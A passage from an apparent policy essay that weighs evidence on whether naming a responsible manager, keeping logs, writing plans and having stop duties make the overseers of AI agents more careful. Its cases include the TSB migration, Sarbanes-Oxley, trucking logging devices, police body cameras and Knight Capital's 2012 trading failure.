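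Some of this caution is not useful. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) reported that existing staff acted more defensively and that fewer people wanted senior roles. The defensiveness seems to have lasted. Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024) found that people working under the regime made more careful and better documented decisions, but also did some things mainly to protect themselves. The same record can serve both purposes. For example, a memo explaining why a manager decided against a cap on rejections may show that the manager considered the question, or only that a lawyer considered it.

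Australia adopted a similar regime for banking executives. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. It found that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable, and linked this feeling to more diligent risk management. The study is stronger than a survey of executives alone because it included people who reported to them. But it relies on participants' accounts of their own organisations, and it cannot show how many failures the extra diligence prevented.

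### How often regulators punish anyone

Enforcement was rare in the early years. According to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*, the FCA opened 34 investigations between March 2016 and September 2020, closed 11 without action and secured one fine. By then the regime covered almost 50,000 firms, though most had joined only nine months earlier. Jones reported for Reuters in December 2020 that lawyers were surprised at how few sanctions had followed. Activity then grew, and Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* counts 47 open FCA investigations into senior managers in April 2022.

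Managers report changing their behaviour, even though the deterrence formula implies that a very low chance of a sanction should produce very little care. People close to the regime, interviewed by Hickman and Brener for *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, tended to think that the lack of enforcement mattered little, except for the signal it sends.

One explanation is that a regulator can use a name long before it imposes any fine. In its letters to firms, the PRA increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each priority. A manager who expects that question soon has a reason to prepare an answer, even if nobody has ever been fined for lacking one. The AI Act lets authorities demand documents and investigate, but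 a company that sells recruitment software will not be supervised continuously, as a large bank is. Requiring a named person without that supervision may therefore produce only part of the effect.

Another possibility is that managers overestimated the danger at first and are now correcting their view. The Prudential Regulation Authority wrote in 2020 that early nervousness had faded as people became familiar with the regime. The Authority presented this as good news, but if nervousness made people careful, some of that care may fade too. Keller and Kokkinis, in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, warn of too little enforcement and of firms that manage their culture by ticking boxes. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, judged the regime fit for purpose in principle but not in practice.

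### The TSB migration

On the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

TSB had outsourced the platform to SABIS, the computing arm of its Spanish parent company, Sabadell, and SABIS relied on suppliers of its own. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) shows that his statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the migration, and that TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's operations unstable.

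Two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter referred to confirmations that SABIS had received or expected from its critical suppliers, which contained caveats. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that it could rely on SABIS's assurance, and he did not attach the letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had scrutinized its suppliers' statements, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches ran into trouble.

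The PRA found that he had failed to take reasonable steps, but not that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of a base figure of £777,357, and cut it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. It considered raising the fine for deterrence but decided this was unnecessary. TSB paid £29.75 million to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA, according to the Bank of England.

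The case shows much of what defenders of naming a responsible person hope for. The regulator did not have to work out who had been in charge, and it sanctioned both the company and a senior executive who had had years to act. TSB could not use Abarca as a "crumple zone" to absorb the blame, since its fine was about 600 times his. The PRA also checked whether the assurance contained any facts, rather than accepting it at face value. A deployer's manager who accepts an AI provider's letter that an agent is "ready" could face the same scrutiny.

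The case is weaker evidence of deterrence. When the migration failed, the regime had applied to Abarca for two years, and he was named as responsible for the risk. The regime may have had some effect, because he was instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date in November 2017. But it did not make him examine the supplier's letter closely, and the fine came five years after the failure.

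We can also use his fine to estimate how much pressure such a sanction puts on a manager. In the earlier example, better testing cut the yearly chance of a serious failure by three percentage points, and good records gave a 50% chance of attribution. A manager who expects a £116,600 fine if a failure is attributed to them would therefore reduce their expected fines by only about £1,750 a year by insisting on the tests. The fine alone will not persuade a manager to argue with the board if they would lose more than that in bonus or goodwill.

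Losing a career is a bigger threat. If failure would also cost the manager £1 million in future earnings, the expected gain from testing rises by £15,000 a year. The six-year references make this threat more credible, and firms told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment. Because the firm pays for testing, a frightened manager may buy more of it than the firm would choose, which is good for applicants up to a point. Or the manager may buy cheaper protection, such as a reassuring letter. The better investment depends on how the regulator treats those letters.

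### The cost of certifying everyone

Britain is cutting the regime back. In July 2025, HM Treasury proposed to halve the regime's regulatory burden, remove the certification of less senior staff from legislation and change how regulators pre-approve senior managers. A first set of simpler rules took effect in stages from 24 April 2026, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead*. The larger changes need legislation.

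The regulators opened consultations on those changes on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year. For some senior roles, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that unsuitable people will be appointed.

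The main cuts are to certification and approval, and they largely preserve the central idea that a senior manager answers for a defined area. This fits the evidence, which was always stronger for senior people than for the staff below them. The cuts also suggest a limit for AI law. Naming one manager for each high-risk system costs little, but annual certificates for everyone who works with the system could cost a great deal, for a benefit that British regulators never measured.

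### Executives who sign the accounts

The United States tried a narrower form of personal responsibility after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports and to state that they have evaluated the controls behind the figures. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison, a far greater threat to the individual than in the TSB case.

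In a related order from the summer of 2002, the US securities regulator told the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, compared the share prices of companies whose executives certified on time with those of companies whose executives did not, and found no significant reaction in either group. Investors apparently learned little from the signatures, but they may already have known whose accounts to distrust, so the result does not rule out changes inside the companies.

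Companies can raise their reported profits through accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies increasingly used estimates this way until 2002, then used them less and real decisions more.

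Defenders of named responsibility predict this kind of change, but executives seem to have shifted from the practice that an investigator could most easily hold against them towards one that looks like ordinary business. Similarly, a manager legally required to sign for the recruitment agent's error rate might improve the agent, but might also narrow the definition of an error.

Other changes may have contributed to the shift. The Act also created a new overseer for auditors and required audits of internal controls, and the scandals had made people more watchful. The study compared periods and had no group of similar companies that faced every reform except certification, so it could not isolate the effect of the signatures.

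### People who expect to explain themselves

Experiments can isolate the effect of accountability, which banking and accounting reforms cannot. Psychologists first studied the problem that accountability was meant to solve. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who performed a simplified flying task for a little over an hour, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

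The aid missed six events. Students who had the aid overlooked 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students who worked without one. The aid gave wrong advice on six other events, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students with the aid still performed better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 events against 84, but they did worse in the cases where their oversight was needed.

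Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability makes people rely less blindly on an automated aid. Participants whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than participants who were not accountable. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had reported a similar benefit among people who perceived themselves as accountable.

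In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights and got a different result. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they went back over the results, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Pilots also answer for their flights every working day, so being told that they were accountable may have added little. A formal letter of appointment could have just as little effect on an overseer who already takes the job seriously.

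In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability improve thinking. People reason more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached the decision than about how it turned out. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who learn of the audience only after committing themselves look for arguments that they were right.

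Research on automated systems has used these findings less than one might expect. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins found "surprisingly little research" on accountability in work with automation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, March 2026) still listed the conditions for effective human oversight among the questions that need answers.

### The manager and the operator

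Most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions hold for a manager who sets an AI system's limits in advance. The manager knows from the start that they may be questioned, and has weeks to think. Under a "reasonable steps" duty, the manager is judged on how they decided, so they can pass even if the system fails. The condition that fits least well is that the audience's views be unknown. Regulators publish guidance, consultants turn it into templates, and a manager who knows which document the authority wants will produce it. An inspector who asks unexpected questions about the testing may improve a manager's thinking more than a detailed form would.

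The manager also works at a level where an intervention can still matter. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which uses data from many cases to redesign or retrain the system. The head of hiring can add a cap on rejections, order a test of the date field or postpone the launch. The banking results apply best to this kind of decision, although the evidence is stronger for changed habits than for fewer failures. They apply less well where nobody yet knows what steps would be reasonable. Unlike checking a supplier's readiness, predicting how an agent will behave after a model update is not a familiar part of a bank executive's job.

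Accountability can make an operator at a screen more attentive, but it cannot give the operator more time to act. The students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge in the red zone before it reset itself. If the threat of being questioned made the recruitment agent's overseer open the alert after ten seconds instead of five minutes, the agent would reject 100 people instead of 3,000. Critics who call every late stop useless overlook this large gain. But if the agent finished the batch in one second, the overseer could not stop it in time, however accountable he or she felt.

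Even the gain for the slower agent may not last. In the laboratory, the aid missed or misreported 12 of every 100 events during a single session, while a working system may go months without a fault. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* lists accountability as one of many influences on overreliance, alongside tiredness, training, workload and screen design. An employer that names the overseer in writing but leaves one person to watch six systems through the night has addressed accountability, the cheapest of these to change, but not tiredness or workload.

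An operator who must answer for outcomes may also stop the agent too often. Whether that is a problem depends on how much harm a pause does. Pausing a recruitment agent delays a letter, but pausing an agent that balances an electricity grid could cause a blackout. The manager therefore has to decide in advance whether the operator should risk stopping the agent unnecessarily or risk letting it run when it should be stopped, and put that decision in writing. An operator who has been told to stop the agent when in doubt is then following an instruction, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

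## Do written plans and records change conduct?

Putting a decision in writing helps only if somebody acts differently because of it. The AI Act's logging articles do not yet apply, so the best evidence comes from truck drivers, police officers and chemical plants.

### Recording the hours or recording the driving

On 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all semi-trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which records how long the driver has been working. The devices are harder to manipulate than the paper logbooks they replaced. The department wanted to keep tired drivers off the road, and had estimated in 2015 that such a rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

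Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of the federal rule requiring monitoring devices in trucks. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group for small carriers, most of which had waited until the devices were required. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. After the rule took effect, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on working hours, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small firms did not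 fall relative to large ones, and may have risen.

Scott and colleagues explain this as *offence displacement*, a criminology term for replacing one offence with another when the first is watched more closely. Drivers who earn more by covering more miles can still drive faster when they can no longer work longer hours. That is a bad exchange, because earlier research links fatal crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

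Comparing small carriers with large ones rules out causes that affected the whole industry, but not causes that affected only small carriers, such as a rise in freight rates that rewarded independent drivers for hurrying. It is therefore less certain that the rule increased speeding than that it reduced hours violations. But even if the devices caused none of the speeding, the study found no sign of the safety gain that the department had predicted.

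A Dutch trial of a different device had a better result. *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents* (1997), from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, covered 840 vehicles, 270 of which carried recorders. Most of the recorders stored data for reconstructing accidents, and employers could confront drivers with the recorded data. The researchers matched seven groups of vehicles with recorders to twelve groups without, and followed each group for at least a year before installation and at least a year after. They estimated that accidents fell by about 20%.

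This is weaker evidence than the American study. The sample was small, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller. The fleet owners had also volunteered and paid for the recorders themselves, so they may have been retraining drivers at the same time. If some of them joined after an unusually bad year, their accidents would probably have fallen anyway.

Still, the two results are consistent. The American device measures working hours, which are only loosely related to crashes, and a driver can keep a perfect record while driving dangerously. The Dutch recorders measured the driving itself, which made it harder for drivers to drive badly and keep a good record.

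Lawmakers could easily make the American mistake in a law on AI logs. Suppose the law required the employer in the recruitment case to record how quickly its overseers open alerts. The easiest way to improve that figure is to send fewer alerts. The average might fall from five minutes to thirty seconds while a fault in the date field no longer raised an alert. It is harder to reduce the share of wrong rejections in a hand-checked random sample without improving the agent. That figure also costs more to collect, which is one reason firms may prefer to report the response time.

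### Whether anyone reads the record

A record can capture the relevant conduct without changing it. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 1,189 police officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them. Officers in the camera group uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 in the other group, so there is little doubt that the recording took place.

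The researchers then compared the two groups over the seven months after cameras arrived in each district. Their main analysis covered the 1,922 officers in the seven ordinary districts. Their best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year (standard error 87) and 57 more complaints (standard error 41). Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The plausible range for force runs from about 100 fewer incidents to about 245 more.

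Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations for the lack of effect. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras. Officers without cameras may have behaved better because colleagues beside them were recording, since about a third of calls brought out officers from both groups. But neither group's figures changed when the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones may already have had any effect that cameras can have, but the police cameras also made no difference at night, when fewer people are filming. The researchers relied on officers' own reports of force, so they could have missed a fall in unreported incidents, although they thought it implausible that this hid a large effect.

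Another possible explanation is the quantity of footage. If each officer with a camera recorded 665 videos a year, averaging 11 minutes, together they would produce around 145,000 hours, enough to keep some 80 people watching full time. An officer could reasonably guess that nobody would watch a particular encounter unless somebody complained. Uber's cameras in Tempe had the same weakness, as do the recordings that brokerage firms make of their dealers' telephone calls. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) points out that even a dealer who knows about the taping may doubt that anyone will review the tapes.

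The recruitment agent's log would be even harder to review. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each entry would get through 360 an hour, or 1% of the agent's 36,000 decisions. Software can search the rest for patterns, but someone must first decide which patterns to look for. If nobody has planned to read a log, it will probably be used only in an inquiry afterwards.

Truck drivers, by contrast, can expect an inspector to check their hours at the roadside. Supply Chain Dive reported that 6% of inspections found an hours violation before the rule, 3.8% while the authorities enforced it lightly, and 2.5% once they enforced it strictly. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), written by the study's researchers for EHS Today, reports that the most serious violations followed a similar pattern, falling by roughly 36% at first and by more than half under strict enforcement.

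Nearly two-thirds of the fall in the overall rate therefore came before strict enforcement began. This gives some support to oversight duties, because it suggests that a record that someone regularly reads has an effect even when sanctions are mild. But drivers knew that stricter enforcement was coming, and some may have been preparing for it. The rest of the fall suggests that penalties have a further effect.

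### Having to write a plan

A duty to plan requires a firm to examine its own process before anything goes wrong. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules of this kind for toxic chemicals. Manufacturing plants had to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. The rules did not limit what a plant could release or require it to install particular equipment.

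Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those that were required to plan with those that were not. Plants required to plan reduced their total toxic releases by more. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

This may be the most encouraging finding for the AI Act, which also lets firms decide much of what goes into the quality management systems it requires. But the plants reported their own releases to the federal inventory that Bennear used. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring may raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects scrutiny but no verification might lower its reported figures more than its actual releases.

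Planning may also work better for chemicals than for AI. A plant pays for its chemicals and again for their disposal, so a review can turn up changes that save money. The plan doesn't change the chance of attribution or the sanction in the deterrence formula, but managers learn that a precaution costs less, or prevents more, than they had assumed. Testing a date field might well be such a precaution, because it takes little work once somebody has thought of it. But a cap on rejections slows down hiring, and the employer will still dislike that however much it plans.

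### When looking makes the penalty worse

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that a higher penalty may persuade a firm not to monitor at all if the firm's own monitoring produces the evidence against it. This objection is more serious than the complaint that nobody reads the files.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a firm whose employees may break the law. If the firm does not monitor them, five do so, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five. If it monitors them, only three break the law, because the others fear that the firm will catch them. But the authorities can now obtain the firm's files, and the probability of detection rises to one in two. With a fine of F for each detected offence, the firm can expect to pay:

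- without monitoring, 5 × 1/5 × F = **F**
- with monitoring, 3 × 1/2 × F = **1.5F**, plus the cost of the monitoring

Monitoring prevents two out of five offences but leaves the firm worse off, no matter how large F is. Giving up monitoring hides failures and also leads to more of them, whereas cutting back the logs in the earlier example only hid them.

The arithmetic carries over to AI with one change. An AI agent does not fear a log as an employee fears a tape recorder, so the fall from five failures to three has to come from engineers who read the log and repair what they find. Suppose that each failure does €10 million of harm and that monitoring costs €2 million. Monitoring is plainly worth having, because it cuts the total cost to society from €50 million to €32 million. Whether the firm wants it depends on how the law sets the fine:

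| Fine for each detected failure | Firm's expected cost without monitoring | Firm's expected cost with monitoring | Does the firm monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20m for every firm | €20m | €32m | No |
| €100m for every firm | €100m | €152m | No |
| €40m without monitoring, €20m with it | €40m | €32m | Yes |

The last row is a version of the remedy Arlen and Kraakman recommend. The law sets out what a firm must monitor and report, imposes a high penalty, and reduces it for firms that comply, though not to zero. The €20 million in the table is the harm from one failure divided by the chance of detection, so a firm that monitors still pays, on average, for all the harm it does. If such firms paid nothing, they would monitor diligently but use the agent for too many risky tasks, because they would not bear the cost of the harm.

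The problem is confined to monitoring, investigating and reporting. An automatic cap on rejections prevents harm without making the remaining failures any easier to trace, so an ordinary liability rule gives the firm a full incentive to install one. Dropping the stop right and relying on the provider's liability might therefore lead a firm to install a cap but not to keep a log.

The visibility of the harm also matters. In the example, monitoring would reduce the firm's expected fines as long as the chance of detection stayed below one in three. When an agent sets fire to a house, the owner and the fire brigade know about it whatever the developer has recorded, so the developer has less to lose by monitoring. In the case of the rejected applicants, the faulty date field may never be discovered unless the employer analyses its own log. The incentive to avoid monitoring is therefore strongest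 when victims cannot see the harm for themselves.

American law had moved towards this remedy before Arlen and Kraakman wrote. The 1991 federal sentencing guidelines reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states gave some legal protection to companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman judged that neither approach gave companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

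The AI Act partly addresses this, because self-reporting can lower a fine, but the Act does not specify by how much. The size of the reduction determines whether a firm gains by monitoring. If the fine in the last row fell only from €40 million to €30 million, a firm that monitored would expect to pay €47 million in total and would do better not to monitor. A firm that cannot predict the reduction may assume it will be small.

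Arlen's argument is a model, and it does not measure how many firms reason this way. The remedy is also hard to apply, because a court or regulator must judge whether a firm's monitoring was good enough. Arlen and Kraakman accept that officials will sometimes get this wrong, but argue that even a poorly specified duty produces some monitoring, where strict liability may produce none. Critics who worry about symbolic compliance would expect firms to set up monitoring programmes just to earn the discount. One answer is to tie the discount to what a firm has found and reported. If an employer's monitoring has never found a fault in its recruitment agent, the regulator should probably check what the monitoring covered.

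### What outsiders can see of AI agents

There is no field study of AI agents like those of trucks and cameras, but there is some evidence on what the agents' makers and researchers choose to describe. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about systems that act on a user's behalf, such as agents that edit software or change airline bookings. They asked whether a reader could tell how each system records its actions, where someone can stop it, and what happens after a mistake.

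Of the 63 documents, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did. Only six made clear where a check comes before an action with real consequences. Four described a check independent of the agent, two described a way to undo or repair the damage, and one described how a person could challenge what had happened, though it was a general work on design and did not concern a working agent.

Shi and DiFranzo's strict definitions explain part of the gap. They counted a document that promised human review without specifying when as only partial evidence of a checkpoint, and 40 documents were in that group. They did not count an agent's retrying a failed task as recovery from an error, because a second attempt does not retract an email the first one sent.

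The audit measures only what is public, and a company may have controls it does not describe. The sample is also a poor guide to companies because 46 of the documents are research papers, and a paper on how an agent edits code has little reason to include a complaints procedure. The pattern was similar in the small group of 17 other documents, with records clearly visible in nine and checkpoints in one. A single researcher did the main coding, and the pair deliberately chose documents rich in technical detail. The figures therefore cannot show how many agents lack a usable way to stop them.

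Developers need records to find bugs and report results, so they will produce many of them without any legal duty. They have no such reason to document who could have stopped the agent or how an outsider can complain. Shi and DiFranzo fear that people will then mistake plentiful records for accountability, although the records give nobody the power to intervene or obtain a remedy. A law that requires "logging" only in general terms may add little to what developers already do.

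### What a log has to contain

According to Shi and DiFranzo's summary, Ezell and colleagues (2025) found that an investigator of an incident with an AI agent needs activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system and information about the tools the agent used. Activity logs alone are not enough, because an entry showing that the agent called a calendar service is of little use to an investigator who does not know what that service could do.

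Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report a three-day exercise in which 30 experts discussed such agents. They describe traceability as the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which an agent acted, including the people involved, the data, the model versions and the approvals. For the purpose of attribution, the test of a log is whether it can tell apart explanations that point to different parties. In the recruitment case it would have to distinguish at least these:

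| Possible cause | Party it points to | What the record must show |
|---|---|---|
| An update broke the date reader | Provider | Which version of the model and software made each decision, and when each update arrived |
| Staff changed the date format in the database | Employer | The data as the agent received it, and where it came from |
| An outside tool returned wrong data | The tool's supplier | Each request to the tool and each reply, with an identifier that also appears in the supplier's log |
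| The agent went beyond its instructions | Provider or employer, depending on who set its limits | The original request, the permissions in force and the person who granted them |
| The overseer ignored a clear warning | Overseer, and whoever arranged the shift | When the alert went out, when someone opened it, and what the screen displayed |
| A manager had refused a cap on rejections | Management | The proposal, the refusal, the reasons and the name |

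Software can record the first five automatically. The last one happened in a meeting or an email months before the failure, so no automatic log will contain it, yet it matters most for holding the people who control budgets responsible. If the law requires only automatic logging, the record will include the overseer's five minutes, timed to the second, but not the manager's refusal. A duty to log the system's actions should therefore come with a duty to record decisions about its limits.

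The entries also have to be connected. Shi and DiFranzo propose that every consequential action carry an identifier linking the request, the permission, the agent's change and any later correction. An applicant who received this identifier with a rejection letter could quote it in a complaint without needing access to the employer's systems. The records should reveal tampering and last long enough for someone to discover the harm. Several companies may supply parts of the agent, and Jenkins and colleagues note that an overseer may need logs that another company controls.

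A log this complete also contains personal information about thousands of job applicants and the staff who watch the agent. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability. Their example is a medical agent, which must be open to audit because its errors can be catastrophic, but whose audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest giving readers access only to what they need, and keeping routine data and evidence for different periods. Shi and DiFranzo similarly propose keeping one underlying record and deriving separate views from it. An applicant, for instance, would see the decision on their own application, while an auditor would see the permissions and versions. These measures do not remove the conflict. A firm that deletes routine entries early to protect privacy may delete the ones that would have shown a slow change in the agent's behaviour, before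 anyone knew they were evidence.

### What keeping records does to the work

Record-keeping also changes the organisation that does it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi et al., 2025) develops this point using Philip Agre's idea of "capture". To track an activity by computer, an organisation divides it into standard units and sets rules for combining them. People come to work in those units, partly because anything else is hard to enter into the system. According to Shi and DiFranzo's summary of the paper, records kept for accountability can rearrange jobs, extend surveillance and provoke resistance.

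In the paper's survey of organisations' practices, the algorithmic systems affected employees in 88% of responses, customers or other individual users in 48%, and people from other organisations in 41%. These percentages show the range of groups that new record-keeping could reach, but they do not measure how often it has changed anyone's work.

Having to record reasons might change the overseer's conduct. Suppose the employer requires a reason every time an overseer stops the agent, and offers a menu of six. An overseer who has a feeling that tonight's rejections look odd, and finds no option for that, has to choose a false reason or let the agent run, which takes no explanation. The employer could correct this by adding a free-text box and by asking for a reason when an overseer dismisses an alert as well, so that both choices take the same effort and leave the same kind of record.

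## Algorithmic trading, where stop duties already meet machine speed

Securities markets had the recruitment agent's problem years before anyone used AI agents. Trading programs send orders in milliseconds or microseconds, too fast for a person to judge each one. Regulators still expect firms to be able to stop these programs, and together their rules attach all four elements of the defence to the stop: a named person, logs, written authority and liability. Firms have worked under such rules since 2011, and some have failed badly, so trading is a close test of what these duties achieve at machine speed.

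The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) shows how quickly a trading error can grow. Programs could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a malfunctioning program repeatedly ordered 300 shares at $20 each, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes before staff noticed. The Commission concluded that controls that act only after an order has gone out are inadequate.

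### The American, European and British rules

The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, which brokers had to follow from July 2011, with some parts delayed until November. Until then, some brokers had let customers trade under the broker's own identifier with no filter, trusting those who said they had controls. The rule ended this "naked" access. A broker must now run automatic checks that reject orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. With narrow exceptions, it must control those checks itself. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whoever wrote the program.

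The most explicit stop duty is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since January 2018. It requires trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets authority, explained that firms do not have to build a single button that cancels everything.

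The same article requires the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. According to the regulation's preamble, a firm cannot withdraw orders effectively unless it knows whose they are. Defenders of stop rights argue that a power to stop brings attribution with it, and trading law makes that connection explicit.

The European records also cover more than the AI Act's logs do. For every material change to its trading software, a firm must be able to show what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. High-frequency traders must keep their order records for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

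Britain kept the European regulation after leaving the EU, and the PRA added its own expectations for the firms it supervises. In supervisory statement SS5/18, the PRA (2018) asks each firm to make a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and to record this in the manager's statement of responsibilities. The firm must keep an inventory of its algorithms and assign an owner to each one. It must also keep an inventory of its risk controls that lists each control's current setting, its owner and who may change it. Kill switches need an owner too, and the firm must test them periodically, including how fast they work.

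| Duty | Where it applies | When it works | Must a person react during the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block orders that exceed set limits | EU, US, UK | Before each order reaches the market | No |
| Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | EU, UK | During the event, automatically | Only to restart it |
| Be able to cancel all open orders | EU, UK | During the event | Yes, unless something triggers it automatically |
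| Raise alerts within five seconds and respond to them | EU, UK | During the event | Yes |
| Have a designated person approve new algorithms and big changes | EU, UK | Before | No |
| Review the controls every year | EU, US, UK | Before | No |
| Have the chief executive certify the controls | US | Before | No |
| Keep inventories and name a senior manager | UK | Before | No |
| Keep order records for five years (high-frequency firms) | EU, UK | After | No |

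Only two of these duties depend on human reactions. The second row may be the most useful model for AI law. Software shuts the program down once it has repeated itself too often, and the program stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Under SS5/18, firms should similarly leave it to a person to restart trading after a kill switch has stopped it, and should record who may do so. A person can make the restart decision because it is less urgent than the decision to stop.

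### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had rewritten part of its order router to join it. The router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges.

The new code reused a software flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using years before but had never deleted. The times in this table come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

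| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg and left it on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest it |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installed the new code in stages and missed one of the eight servers; nobody checked the work |
| 1 August, about 8:01 | Knight's systems began to email staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled"; 97 of these emails went out before the market opened |
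| 9:30 | The market opened. Seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping |
| At the opening | Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match |
| The next 45 minutes | Technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then began to make the same error |
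| About 10:15 | Knight stopped the orders |

By then 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

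People at Knight had 89 minutes to read the emails and 45 minutes to stop the router. The emails went to staff who generally did not read messages of that type, because Knight had never meant them as alerts. The firm's main tool for monitoring its positions raised no alarms, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they tried to repair the router while it ran.

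Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the position built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in the first second. A working automatic limit would have ended the episode before anyone noticed, with a loss of perhaps $140,000.

### What Knight's duties had not achieved

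Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for a year. Knight had done an initial assessment, written supervisory procedures, carried out periodic reviews and obtained its chief executive's signature, but the SEC found fault with all four.

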